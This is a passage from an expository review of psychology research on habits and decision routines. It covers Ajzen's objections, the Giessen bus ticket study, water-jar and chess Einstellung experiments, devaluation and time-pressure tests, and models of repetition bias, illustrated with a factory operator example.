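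Icek Ajzen has made a broader version of this objection since the 1980s. In his theory of planned behaviour, people act on intentions, which depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how easy or difficult they expect the act to be ("perceived behavioural control"). He argues that saying people repeat an act because they have a tendency to repeat it explains nothing. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, report his example of a person said to be on time because of a tendency to be punctual, when being punctual just means being on time.

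The disagreement can be put as an equation:

behaviour = b₁·intention + b₂·perceived control + b₃·past behaviour

Ji and Wood (2007) report in *Habitual purchase and consumption* that Ajzen thought intention and perceived control should fully account for the effects of earlier experience, which would make b₃ zero. In most studies b₃ is above zero, and habit researchers take this unexplained effect as a sign of habit.

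Bamberg, Ajzen and Schmidt (2003), in *Choice of travel mode in the theory of planned behavior*, reply that the remainder could come from any stable factor missing from the equation, such as a person's self-image or the regret they expect to feel. It could also come from people who repeatedly intend to take the bus but find that they can't. As long as the causes of a choice stay the same, the choice will too, and past behaviour will predict it whether or not anyone has a habit. Researchers can test for habit by changing those causes.

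In 1994 the University of Giessen in Germany introduced a ticket that gave students unlimited travel on local buses. Every student had to pay 39 marks a term (about $23) for it with their fees. Bamberg and colleagues surveyed students about two months before the ticket arrived and again a year later. Of the 1,036 who answered both times, between 578 and 592 gave complete enough answers for the analyses.

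The share of students who had come by car that day fell from 46 to 31 per cent, and the share who had come by bus rose from 15 to either 30 or 36 per cent (the paper gives both figures).

Before the ticket, the theory's variables explained 47 per cent of the variation in who took the bus, and adding past bus use raised this to 64 per cent. After the ticket, the theory's variables again explained 47 per cent, but adding the students' bus use from before the ticket did not improve the prediction. Past behaviour also lost its predictive value for driving. Bamberg and colleagues conclude that the students had been paying enough attention to their situation to notice the ticket and see that it mattered to them, and so had been making a reasoned choice all along.

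They also tested habit directly, using the quick-choice measure. In the second survey, students named the means of transport they would use for ten activities, such as visiting a friend or going to the cinema. If past bus use affects present bus use through habit, adding this measure to the equation should make the direct effect of past use disappear. The coefficient for recent past use was 0.31 both with and without the habit measure.

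For driving, the same step cut the coefficient by more than half, from 0.28 to 0.13, though Bamberg and colleagues describe this as a small effect.

The test is weaker evidence against habit than it seems. Most of the ten activities were leisure trips, and a student who takes the bus to campus every day may well drive to a lake in summer. The survey was also sent by post, so nobody could make people answer quickly, as it asked them to. Bamberg and colleagues warn that the scores may reflect a general intention, and that a better measure might ask about the specific trip.

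Other features of the study may have exaggerated the support for the theory of planned behaviour. Students reported their intention for the next trip on the same form as the trip they had made that day, so one answer may have influenced the other. Every student received the ticket, so there was no comparison group, although the researchers knew of no other event that would explain the change.

### The reply from habit researchers

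Habit researchers can accept nearly all of these findings. Ouellette and Wood had already argued that past behaviour affects later behaviour directly in stable settings, but through intentions in unstable ones. On that view, past bus use should stop predicting later bus use once the university changes the terms of travel. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt make the same argument in *Changing circumstances, disrupting habits* (2005), based on how habits depend on cues. Researchers have since looked for this disruption in house moves and transport strikes.

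Bamberg and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply and called it circular. If every change in behaviour counts as proof that the old habit had been disrupted, no result could count against habit. The criticism is fair unless habit researchers can say beforehand which changes will disrupt a habit.

The cue account predicts that strong car habits should have survived the free bus ticket, because the ticket changed the cost of a bus journey but left the cues in place. The car still stood outside in the morning, and the lecture still began at the same time. Strong habits may have survived even though the number of students who drove fell by about a third, since those who stopped may have had weak habits. The data can't show whether this happened, because the researchers did not measure habit until the second survey, after the students had already changed how they travelled.

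Students also didn't have to search for news of the ticket. The student newspaper ran articles about it, student representatives held meetings, the students voted on it, and the charge then appeared in their fees. The study shows that news can reach people in the middle of a routine when others bring it to them, which fits the finding of Verplanken and colleagues that people with strong habits look up less for themselves. In the chocolate plant, the equivalent of the ticket would be a supervisor who tells every operator in person about the thinner film. A material code on a page that operators have to open is much closer to the laboratory tasks.

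The two sides disagree less about automaticity than their conclusions suggest. In *Predicting behavior from actions in the past* (1998), Aarts, Verplanken and van Knippenberg proposed that automatic processes guide habitual choices, rather than a fresh decision based on attitudes and intentions. Bamberg and colleagues agree that people do not decide anew each morning how to get to campus. They think people retrieve a stored intention with little effort, while still monitoring their surroundings. Their example is someone at a party who holds out a hand to every new acquaintance without thinking, but stops on noticing that the hand is wet from a spilled drink. The remaining dispute is over how much people notice through this monitoring, and whether it weakens as a habit gets stronger.

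Interviews do not resolve this. Haggar (2016), in *Habit Discontinuity and Travel Choices*, interviewed 29 commuters, who gave reasons for their choice of transport and did not describe it as habitual. They used that word for frequent journeys along familiar routes. Their answers fit Ajzen's view that people decide for reasons and then carry out the decision with little thought. But people can usually give a good reason for what they do every day, even when that reason no longer influences them.

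A better test would measure habit before the news arrives, leave the usual cues unchanged, and record who notices the news. Even then, people with strong habits would differ from others in where they live, what they know and what they like. To rule out those differences, an experimenter must randomly assign who practises a choice and for how long.

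## Experiments that train a routine and then change the situation

Experimenters can train a new preference in volunteers instead of looking for people who already have a habit. They give the volunteers an unfamiliar decision, such as which of four decks to draw a card from, and arrange the payoffs so that one choice does best. The volunteers repeat the decision until most of them favour that choice. The experimenters then change the payoffs so that another choice does better, and count how often the volunteers stay with the old one.

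In the best of these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to practise a lot or a little, so the groups should start with similar tastes and knowledge. The researchers also know when the situation changed and what the best choice was afterwards, which is rarely clear in everyday life.

### Luchins's water jars

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published an early experiment of this kind in 1942, using arithmetic puzzles. Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe one of them. Volunteers had to imagine three empty jars that held 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and to measure out exactly 100. They could fill the largest jar, pour off 21 units into the first, and then pour off 3 units twice into the smallest:

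127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins set several puzzles that asked people to measure out a target amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. The same method solved them all, which was to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice (B − A − 2C). He then set a puzzle that also had a shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, for example, the practised method works, because 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but so does filling A and pouring off enough to fill C once, because 23 − 3 = 20.

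Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) recount in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that most of Luchins's participants kept using the long method. He then gave them a puzzle that only the short method would solve. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25. Many participants said the puzzle had no solution, though people who had not practised the long method solved it quickly. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

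Luchins believed that one practice puzzle had as much effect as many, but he never tested this systematically. Crooks and McNeil (2009) did in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, randomly assigning 81 students to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice puzzles. Every student was then given two puzzles that could be solved by either the long or the short method, one that only the short method could solve, and two more that either could solve.

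| Number of practice puzzles | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both early test puzzles | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the puzzle that needs the short method | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both later test puzzles | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Luchins was nearly right about the early test puzzles, since a single practice puzzle was enough to stop most students from using the short method. But he was wrong about the puzzle that the long method can't solve. Everyone who had done ten practice puzzles solved it, but fewer than half of those who had done forty did. The groups averaged only 13 or 14 students, so one or two people could change a percentage considerably, but the overall decline was large.

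Using the long method is not a mistake when it works. Crooks and McNeil had asked the students to work as quickly as they could without losing accuracy, and looking for a shortcut takes time. The effort account can therefore explain why students kept using the long method on the early test puzzles. It has more trouble explaining why they used it on the puzzle where it gives a wrong answer, because there they had good reason to look for another method.

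Meeting that puzzle seems to have weakened the routine. Among students who had done ten practice puzzles, use of the short method rose from zero before it to 60 per cent afterwards. The failure of their routine may have surprised them into thinking again, as the autopilot model predicts, or they may simply have learned the short method from the puzzle.

### Chess players who went on looking at the familiar answer

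All the numbers in a jar puzzle are in plain view, so Luchins could not tell which ones people were considering. Bilalić and colleagues solved this problem by using chess. They showed expert players a position and asked for the shortest way to win. The position allowed a five-move win that every good player knows, the "smothered mate", and a less familiar win in three moves.

All the players found the smothered mate quickly and then said they were looking for a shorter win. Half of the International Masters found the three-move win, compared with 18 per cent of the Masters, the next rank down, and none of the Candidate Masters, the rank below that. When the experimenters moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, every player found the three-move win.

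Chess ratings can be used to measure the size of this effect. The experimenters gave weaker players the version without the smothered mate and compared them with the experts whose version included this familiar solution. The experts did about as well as players rated three standard deviations below them, to whom they would almost never lose a game.

The experimenters then recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters and measured how long they looked at squares that mattered to only one of the two solutions. Players given the version with the smothered mate kept looking at its squares while they believed they were searching for alternatives, and spent little time on the squares needed for the short win. None of them found it. In the version without the smothered mate, players at first divided their attention evenly between the two sets of squares, then focused on those for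 the short win just before announcing the answer.

The players kept going over the smothered mate after they had found it, which is good evidence of one-sided search. Studying it again could not give them a shorter win, so players trying to save effort would have stopped or looked at the rest of the board. The weighting account predicts that they would keep returning to the mate, because in that account the leading option draws attention to the facts in its favour. Some players may have been checking that the mate worked or trying to shorten it by a move, but neither is likely to explain why they kept studying it to the end.

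The familiar idea also affected players after it had stopped being useful. Players who had failed on the first position took an average of 78 seconds to solve the second, compared with 37 seconds for equally strong players who had never seen the first.

But experts do abandon a familiar move that is plainly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, used positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. All of the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. For our chocolate-wrapping operator, a usual temperature that still gives adequate seals corresponds to the smothered mate, and one that melts the film corresponds to the blunder. On this evidence, the operator is more likely to miss the chance of a better seal than to keep melting film.

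### Time pressure and novelty in the trucking game

Tilmann Betsch, whose preference theory underlies the weighting account, and his colleagues trained routines in the laboratory rather than relying on ones people already had, as chess players do. In *Behavioral routines in decision making* (Betsch, 1998), participants repeatedly faced the same choice of route in a computer trucking game. Once they had acquired a routine, they played a final round in which the usual route was no longer suitable and there were signs of this. Some participants had to choose under time pressure, and some saw the task presented in a new way.

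Time pressure made participants much more likely to keep to the routine. When the presentation changed, they left the routine more often, took longer to choose, and reported thinking more. Maué (2015), in *Anything New about Hand Washing?*, reports that players became more willing to change not only when the screen looked obviously different, but also when it had only a minor addition.

The effect of time pressure fits every account of why people stop looking. The effect of novelty is more informative, because a redesigned screen gives players no information about the roads. The cue account explains this effect by the partial loss of the habitual cue. The effort account can also explain it if players reasonably took the new screen as a sign that other things had changed too. An experimenter would have to change the screen and convince players that the roads were the same to distinguish between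 these two accounts.

*When prior knowledge overrules new evidence* (Betsch, Brinkmann and colleagues, 1998), a second study, tested whether a routine lasts for a week. In the first session, participants chose repeatedly among three options described by several attributes, sometimes with plenty of time and sometimes with little. The experimenters set the payoffs so that a person who adapted sensibly to the time available would mostly choose the same option. Participants came to choose it about 65 per cent of the time. A week later they faced similar problems in which the payoffs favoured switching away from it.

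With little time pressure, participants' choices matched the new payoffs almost perfectly. With more pressure, they went back to the routine option more often, even though the evidence was against it and they were still choosing sensibly for people in a hurry. If haste had only made them use less of the evidence, they should have made mistakes in all directions. Their mistakes instead favoured the routine option, which suggests that their past choices had a separate influence.

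Under low time pressure, participants who had learned a routine adapted almost perfectly when they returned a week later to a changed situation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people pick their usual option whatever the circumstances.

*Oops, I did it again* (Betsch, Haberstroh, Molter and Glöckner, 2004) examines how people may relapse into a routine they have decided to leave. An operator who knows about the thinner film could make this slip when a line has stopped and a supervisor is waiting, much as hurried people went back to their practised keys in the experiment with Phoenician letters. A short delay before the restart button works might prevent the slip, but a notice about the film would not, because the operator already knows about it.

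### Fifteen repetitions or thirty

If a routine grows stronger with practice, people who have practised it more should find it harder to leave. In *The Effects of Routine Strength on Adaptation and Information Search*, Betsch, Haberstroh and colleagues (2001) tested this by varying the amount of practice. In their first experiment, as Maué describes it, participants played a simulation game with three options and learned that one was the most profitable. The game was designed to steer them into choosing that option either 15 or 30 times. A week later a different option was best, and the game made this clear. Only the participants with 30 repetitions still leaned towards the old option.

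In the 1998 study with a week's delay, unhurried participants showed no such leaning. Their routine may have been weaker, but the two studies also used different games, so comparing them cannot show whether the strength of the routine explains the difference.

The second experiment of 2001 is the most relevant to information search. Participants again acquired a weak or a strong routine in a game. The experimenters then told them that their next decision would be final and binding, and that they could first get information about the options from a research institute in the game. Some of this information supported what participants had learned, and some went against it. Both groups favoured the supporting information, but participants with a strong routine did so much more.

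Differences in personality or circumstances could explain the results of the travel studies, but they cannot easily explain this result because the experimenters controlled the amount of practice. Someone who has seen 30 good outcomes has more evidence, and so more reason to feel sure, than someone who has seen 15. That is a reason to look up less information of every kind, but not to prefer information that agrees with one's view. Participants may have wanted reassurance before a final choice, but their search would still have been one-sided.

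When the experimenters presented the last decision as a new situation, using instructions that differed only slightly in wording, participants with a strong routine no longer favoured information supporting their usual option. They even tended to look for information against it, and the routine no longer affected their final choice.

A few words were enough to do this, so people with a strong routine could evidently still search evenly. They searched one-sidedly when they thought the decision was another of the same kind. In most workplaces, people get no sign that a familiar decision has become a new one, and the stopped machine looks the same to the operator on the day the film changes as it did the day before.

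Maué's own experiment gives some idea of how large the one-sidedness is. Students in Vienna played a hospital purchasing manager who bought supplies from one of four factories each month. One factory did better than the rest. Only students who had bought from it at least fifty times and made 1,500 euros of imaginary profit went on to the next stage. Nine of the 72 recruits never learned the routine, and other exclusions left a sample of 51.

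These students then saw 24 newspaper headlines, three favourable and three unfavourable for each factory, and could buy the articles for 50 euros each before making a last decision. Articles counted as supporting if they had good news about the student's usual factory or bad news about its rivals. Students bought an average of 2.8 supporting articles and 2.2 opposing ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When Maué gave more weight to the stronger headlines, the difference just reached statistical significance but was still small (about a quarter of a standard deviation).

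The headlines showed whether the news was good or bad, so the students' choices of which articles to buy reflect what they wanted to read. In many real tasks, people cannot tell in advance which facts will suit them. Every student had also acquired the routine, so the experiment does not show how people without one would have chosen among the headlines.

In the final decision, 47 of the 51 stayed with the usual factory. They had seen it do well for fifty rounds or more and had no bad results since, so staying was reasonable.

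Maué hoped to show that washing one's hands works as a sign of novelty and so removes the one-sidedness. Students who cleaned their hands with a sanitiser chose the same kinds of article as students who rolled a ball between their palms. But the sanitiser group reported that using it hardly felt like washing their hands, so the experiment was a poor test of the idea.

### When bad results are not enough

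In most of these games the payoffs vary by chance, so a person who sticks with an option through a few bad results may be reasoning well. It is worth working out how long they should persist.

Suppose a deck has produced a gain on 80 per cent of draws, and that if it has changed it now does so on only 50 per cent. (Maué used these two rates for the best factory and the next best, with payoffs adapted from the card-deck study.) Someone who trusts the deck might start by putting the odds that it has changed at 1 to 99. A loss is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely from a changed deck as from an unchanged one, and a gain is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely. A gain and a loss together therefore multiply the odds by

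2.5 × 0.625 ≈ 1.56

A changed deck will produce about one loss for every gain, and it takes ten such pairs to bring the odds that the deck has changed close to even. So an ideal reasoner would draw from the bad deck about twenty times before concluding that a change was more likely than not. Persistence for five or ten draws is therefore weak evidence of routine, and experimenters need a benchmark like this or a comparison group with less practice.

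In *Has the World Changed?*, participants who had learned to prefer one of four decks tended strongly to stay with it despite negative feedback. The experimenters tested whether another person's example would help. In one experiment, participants played alongside a confederate, someone who secretly worked for the experimenters and made the correct choice on most trials. In another, they played alongside a computer that also chose correctly on most trials. The confederate weakened the routine more than the computer did.

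The experimenters propose that seeing the confederate change decks suggested to participants that the situation had changed, so they reassessed it. The confederate's draws also gave participants information about the other decks, but the results indicated that neither this information alone nor simple copying explained the benefit.

The published version of *Has the World Changed?* (2015) fits this explanation. Some participants saw the confederate's choices while they were learning, some after the payoffs had changed, and some in both phases. Those who saw the choices in both phases were the most likely to realise that something was different. They had watched someone who favoured the same deck as they did abandon it, whereas participants who saw the confederate only after the change could take the choices as a sign of different preferences.

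Participants who paid attention only to their own routine would not have benefited from the confederate. In a factory, the confederate's equivalent would be a colleague on the next line who has always used the same temperature and turns it down one morning.

### Routines for how to decide

In 2006, Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer used a stock-market game to study strategy routines, or practised ways of deciding. *The importance of learning when making inferences* (Rieskamp, 2008) describes and reanalyses their study. In each of 160 rounds, participants had to choose the most promising of three shares. They could buy up to four facts about each share, and each fact cost 4 per cent of what they would gain.

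Some participants played a version of the game that rewarded a frugal strategy, in which they looked at the most reliable kind of fact, chose the share it favoured, and looked further only if that fact did not settle the choice. Others played a version that rewarded an elaborate strategy, in which they weighed several facts for each share and added them up. After 80 rounds, Bröder and Schiffer switched half of the participants to the other version.

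Rieskamp classified most participants as having learned the better strategy. In the first half, 79 per cent used the frugal strategy when it was better, and 58 per cent used the elaborate strategy when that was better. After the switch, only 27 per cent of those who had learned the frugal strategy changed to the elaborate one, compared with 70 per cent who used it in the group for whom it had been better all along.

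Switching in the other direction seemed easier, as 65 per cent of the people who had learned the elaborate strategy used the frugal one when it became the better choice. But Bröder and Schiffer, who allowed for more varieties of the elaborate strategy in their own analysis, found no such change. Which routine is harder to leave therefore depends on how researchers classify the players' strategies.

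People who kept the elaborate strategy in the frugal version were paying for facts they did not need. *Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) suggests that participants feel safer when they have used all the information, and have to learn that they can ignore some of it. It cites an experiment in which 38 per cent of participants kept buying a useless fact. So a routine does not always reduce search. If people have practised a strategy that involves a lot of search, habit may preserve that search. For example, an operator who learned the job on an unreliable machine may still read every gauge on a reliable one.

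According to Bröder and Newell, hinting to some participants that the stock-market game had changed only marginally reduced their attachment to the old strategy. Moving participants to a similar but different task also had only a marginal effect. Reframing the decision had been far more effective in the Betsch group's 2001 experiment. One likely reason is that players who knew the stock-market game had changed still had to discover a better strategy by trial and error, while Betsch's participants only had to choose which articles to read.

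Rieskamp doubts that routine is needed to explain these results. In his model, each strategy has a running total, q, of the payoffs it has brought, and people choose a strategy with a probability equal to its share of all the totals:

chance of using strategy i = qᵢ / (sum of all q)

After each round, the payoff is added to the total for the strategy the person used. Suppose the frugal strategy has a total of 800 and the elaborate one 200. The person will use the elaborate strategy on 20 per cent of rounds. If it brings a payoff of 20 on the next round, its share rises to 220/1,020, or 21.6 per cent. The better strategy's share rises slowly because its total starts low and the person seldom tries it.

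A person like this looks stuck but is still learning from results. Rieskamp points out that the participants' choices shifted gradually after the change, which suggests that they were still responding to their payoffs. They adapted faster than the model predicted. With the values that fitted the data, the model would have needed about 100 more rounds before the elaborate strategy became the more likely choice. Adding a rule by which old payoffs fade from memory made the predicted change more realistic, but for 90 of the 120 participants the improvement did not justify the extra complexity.

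The gradual shift is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is an average over many people. The average would also have moved slowly if some participants had changed strategy abruptly at different moments while others never noticed anything. The disagreement is also partly about words. A total of past payoffs that keeps someone from trying a better strategy has much the same effect as what Betsch and his colleagues call a routine. They differ from Rieskamp mainly on whether people keep monitoring the results.

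People who were new to the game could adapt to its rewards. Across 11 such groups, Bröder and Newell found that the more the game rewarded the frugal strategy, the more participants used it (a correlation of 0.83). The groups that did not fit this pattern had first learned a different version of the game.

Practice may produce an option routine or a strategy routine, and which one is not obvious beforehand. *Do people learn option or strategy routines in multi-attribute decisions* tested this with tasks in which both would have worked equally well. In the first experiment, participants mostly learned a strategy routine. In the second, subtle cues directed participants' attention to different aspects of the feedback during learning, which strongly affected which routine they formed.

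The wording of a message on a wrapping machine might be enough to change which routine the operator learns. A screen that shows "140 °C: good seal" after each restart draws attention to the temperature and may teach the operator to repeat it. If the screen instead says that the setting matched the film, the operator may learn to check the setting against the film. Only this second routine would still work when the film changes. Nobody seems to have tested this with real operators.

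### From an hour's practice to years on the job

Almost every feature of the situation that these experimenters varied affected how long people kept to a trained routine. They dropped it sooner when they had more time, when the screen looked unfamiliar, when a colleague changed course, or when the familiar move was plainly a blunder. It is therefore too strong to say that people follow trained routines "regardless of context". They did so mainly when the old choice still worked tolerably, when chance made the results hard to interpret, or when they had to hurry, and these conditions are common at work.

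A defender of the stronger claim can object that such training does not produce real habits. Betsch's participants repeated the routine 15 or 30 times, and Maué's did so at least 50 times in a single session. The volunteers in Lally and colleagues' study needed weeks or months to approach their highest level of automaticity. Maué also suggests that laboratory routines rest more on conscious evaluation than on automatic responses. If so, these experiments mostly test the weighting account, and someone who adapts easily after 30 choices in a game might still adapt badly after ten years of working at a machine.

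More practice may not always make people more rigid. Crooks and McNeil discuss a theory in which flexibility falls at first and then recovers, because a fully automatic method leaves the mind free to reflect. Researchers have found such a recovery in babies who reach for a hidden object. Crooks and McNeil saw no sign of it in their students, but they stopped at forty puzzles.

In the chess study, the strongest players were the least affected by the familiar solution. They had probably practised more than the others and had certainly learned more. But chess players face thousands of different positions and many opponents who exploit careless moves. An operator who clears the same stoppage every day doesn't get that variety, so the chess result is only limited evidence that experience would protect the operator from relying on habit.

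The Betsch group's games also leave it unclear whether participants stayed with the practised option because they had chosen it so often or because it had rewarded them so well. That option gave the best rewards during training. Participants with thirty repetitions had chosen it twice as often as those with fifteen, and had therefore collected twice as many rewards from it.

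## Laboratory tests of whether repetition alone is enough

If the wrapping-machine operator keeps using the usual temperature after the film changes, he or she may be acting from habit, or may still think well of that temperature because it has produced hundreds of good seals. To distinguish these explanations, some researchers make the reward worthless after training and see whether the act continues. Others fit mathematical models that estimate the effects of repetition and reward separately.

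### Making the outcome worthless

The devaluation test comes from experiments like those in which rats kept pressing a bar for food they no longer wanted. Participants first learn that an act brings a certain outcome. The experimenter then makes that outcome worthless and lets them perform the act again without delivering any outcomes, so they cannot learn from new results. People who were acting for the outcome should stop, while those who carry on are presumably acting from habit. If habits grow with practice, people with more training should carry on more.

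In a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, some for one day and others for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce such an effect. In one of them, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Students with the longer training were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. Ninety-nine trials is not much practice, but de Wit and colleagues also repeated the three-day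 snack experiment twice, with larger groups than the original, and again found no effect of training.

Two other teams, led by Pool and by Gera, have since repeated the snack experiment and found no effect of longer training. Most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack however long they had trained. Both teams suggested that the task creates habits within a single day, so further practice can add little.

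In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack. They knew they would not have to eat it during the test and may have been saving it for later. The team therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, a message told the 107 participants that one of the two pictures would now cost them money. The length of training again made no difference, but this time most people responded less for the devalued picture. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the message. In the two earlier teams' data, people were also more likely to keep pressing if eating the snack had done little to put them off it.

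Wood and colleagues thought no experiment could rule out hidden goals, such as still wanting the snack. In this experiment, the researchers could test for that goal because, before the test began, they had asked each person how much they still liked the outcome. The answers suggest that much of the apparent habit in this task was people pursuing something they wanted.

A different test gave the same result. In three experiments reported in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, the reward kept its value, but pressing the key began to make the reward less likely. People with three days of extra training reduced their key pressing as much as people with less training.

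There is at least one exception. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile app game, designed to make training more like everyday life, in which longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. However, the most engaged players, who had the most practice and rewards, were more likely than others to stop when the outcome lost its value, so even in this study the number of repetitions was a poor guide to who had formed a habit.

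### Habits that appear only in a hurry

People may form habits in these experiments but have enough time to suppress them. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) tested this by limiting the time for each response. According to *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four stimuli. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the stimuli. When participants had to answer very fast, the group that had practised longer pressed the old keys more often than the other group. When participants had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

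Several teams have since confirmed that people make these slips when they have little time to prepare and rarely make them otherwise. But swapping keys differs from making an outcome worthless, so Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* They gave two groups of nearly thirty people the same six days of training, 1,440 trials in all. Participants learned whether to telephone or cycle to each of four organisations so that a character in the game could either meet people or enjoy nature. On the seventh day, one group learned that two organisations now required the opposite response. The other group learned that the character was bored with one outcome, so they should no longer respond to the organisations that led to it.

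In the group with changed responses, old responses were common when people had less than half a second to prepare, and fell by 28 percentage points when they had more than 1.1 seconds. In the group with a devalued outcome, extra time did not reduce responses to the organisations they should have ignored. Hurried people in this group were more likely to do nothing, even when they should have responded. After adjusting for this, Rafei and colleagues found that habitual responses declined slightly with more time, but much less than in the other group.

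Participants in the devaluation group had also begun to forget what their responses were for. Before training they matched 93 per cent of the organisations to the right outcome, and six days later only 79 per cent. Those who remembered less also tended to distinguish less between the valued and the devalued outcome. Someone who has forgotten which organisation leads to which outcome can make the same error as someone with a strong habit, though a reminder should be enough to correct it. (The experimenters did correct people's mistakes before the test, but some may have forgotten again.)

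These time limits are far shorter than those in most work with machines. An operator under pressure to restart a line in ten seconds still has many times the 600 milliseconds at which the effect of practice disappeared in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment. Such slips could explain why an operator who knows about the new film presses the wrong button, but they explain less convincingly why an operator with time to read the material code does not look at it.

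Years of practice might have a stronger effect. Rafei and colleagues describe an experiment by Du and Haith that tested how well hurried people could withhold a response. Practice made withholding it harder only when the responses relied on associations people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

### Adding repetition to learned value

Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, tried to keep the value of two options equal while people chose one of them more often. They ran nine tasks with 351 participants and reanalysed six earlier datasets from another 350. In one task, participants chose between symbols A and B on some trials and between C and D on others. A and C each paid off 70 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and D 20 per cent. After thirty choices between each pair, participants chose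 between A and C for the first time. Neither was better, but 73 per cent of the 94 people who did this task or a close variant picked C.

An established explanation is that people learn relative values. C looks good beside D, which seldom gives a reward, while A looks ordinary beside B. Wagner and colleagues propose instead that people soon settle on C because D is clearly worse, and then prefer C because they have chosen it more often. To test this, they gave another 49 participants fifty choices between A and B but thirty between C and D. Relative value still favoured C, because D was still a weaker rival than B, but this time 71 per cent picked A over C.

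In Wagner and colleagues' model, the pull of each option is the sum of two quantities:

pull = Q + R

Q is the learned value, a running estimate of the option's reward, and R is the repetition bias. Each time a person chooses an option, its R moves a fraction η of the way towards 1, and the R of the rejected option moves the same fraction of the way towards 0, regardless of the reward. The odds of choosing one option over another are e^(β × difference in pull), where β measures how closely choices follow the pull.

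Suppose R starts at zero, η is 0.02, and someone chooses A on all fifty occasions and C on all thirty. R is then 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.636 for A and 1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.455 for C, a difference of about 0.18. If the learned values are equal and β is 3, this person will pick A about 63 per cent of the time. If C's learned value were 0.2 higher than A's, they would pick C slightly more often. A repetition bias of this size can therefore decide a choice only when the learned values are close.

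This model fitted 12 of the 15 datasets better than any other model tested and came second in the other three. The best-fitting model varied more between individuals. In the task with 94 people, this model fitted 43 per cent of participants best, and the relative-value model fitted 44 per cent best.

### The case for biased learning

Equal payoff rates do not fully separate repetition from reward, because the option chosen more often also earns more rewards in total. If A and C both pay off 70 per cent of the time, someone who picks A fifty times and C thirty times collects about 35 rewards from A and 21 from C. Participants in Wagner and colleagues' tasks also saw more results for the option they encountered more often, and they may have preferred it because they felt surer of it.

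They may also have learned about their own choices in a biased way. Suppose that whenever a chosen option pays off, a person moves its learned value a fifth of the way towards 1, but when it fails they move it only a tenth of the way towards 0. For an option that pays off 70 per cent of the time, the value settles where the two movements balance:

0.7 × 0.2 × (1 − Q) = 0.3 × 0.1 × Q

This gives Q ≈ 0.82, while someone who learned equally from both results would settle at 0.70. The biased learner overrates the options they choose and so keeps choosing them, even with no repetition bias. If learning is slow, fifty choices will inflate the value more than thirty will, so this account can also explain why people came to prefer A.

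Participants afterwards rated the options they had chosen more often as better, even when the true payoffs were equal. These ratings do not show whether repetition alone is enough. Repetition may have raised participants' opinion of an option, or they may have repeated the choice because they already thought well of it.

Wagner and colleagues also fitted their models with separate learning rates for chosen and unchosen options, and got mostly similar results. This check helps, but it does not test the bias in the example, which depends on whether the news is good or bad. The researchers acknowledge that their main regressions do not control for asymmetric learning.

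A more direct test is to make people repeat an option they would not otherwise choose. In two of the older datasets, the experimenters sometimes blocked the best option, so participants chose the second-best more often. They later preferred it to options of equal value that they had chosen less often, as a repetition bias would predict. But the model fitted these data considerably better when Wagner and colleagues excluded the blocked trials when calculating the repetition bias. Repeating an option may therefore do less to build a preference when the person would rather have chosen something else.

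Devaluation could help to settle the dispute, because an inflated opinion of gold bars should disappear once they cost money, while a repetition bias should remain. Most of Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' participants chose gold bars less often after devaluation, but by the formula above, such a large change in value would also have outweighed a modest repetition bias.

### A weaker effect when the best choice keeps changing

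Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, used a task in which the best choice changed from trial to trial. Their 70 participants had six seconds to steer a figure through four moves on a grid, trying to get as close as possible to a target number of points. The experimenters highlighted a default route, which was among the best on 44 per cent of trials and never earned less than about half the maximum reward.

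Participants took the default route on just over half of the 320 trials. The route was worth the same in both halves of the experiment, so if repetition had strengthened their preference for it, they should have taken it more in the second half. Their use of it rose only from 53 to 55 per cent, which could be chance. They tried fewer routes as time went on, but those who narrowed their range also tended to earn more, so they may have been learning which routes were worth more.

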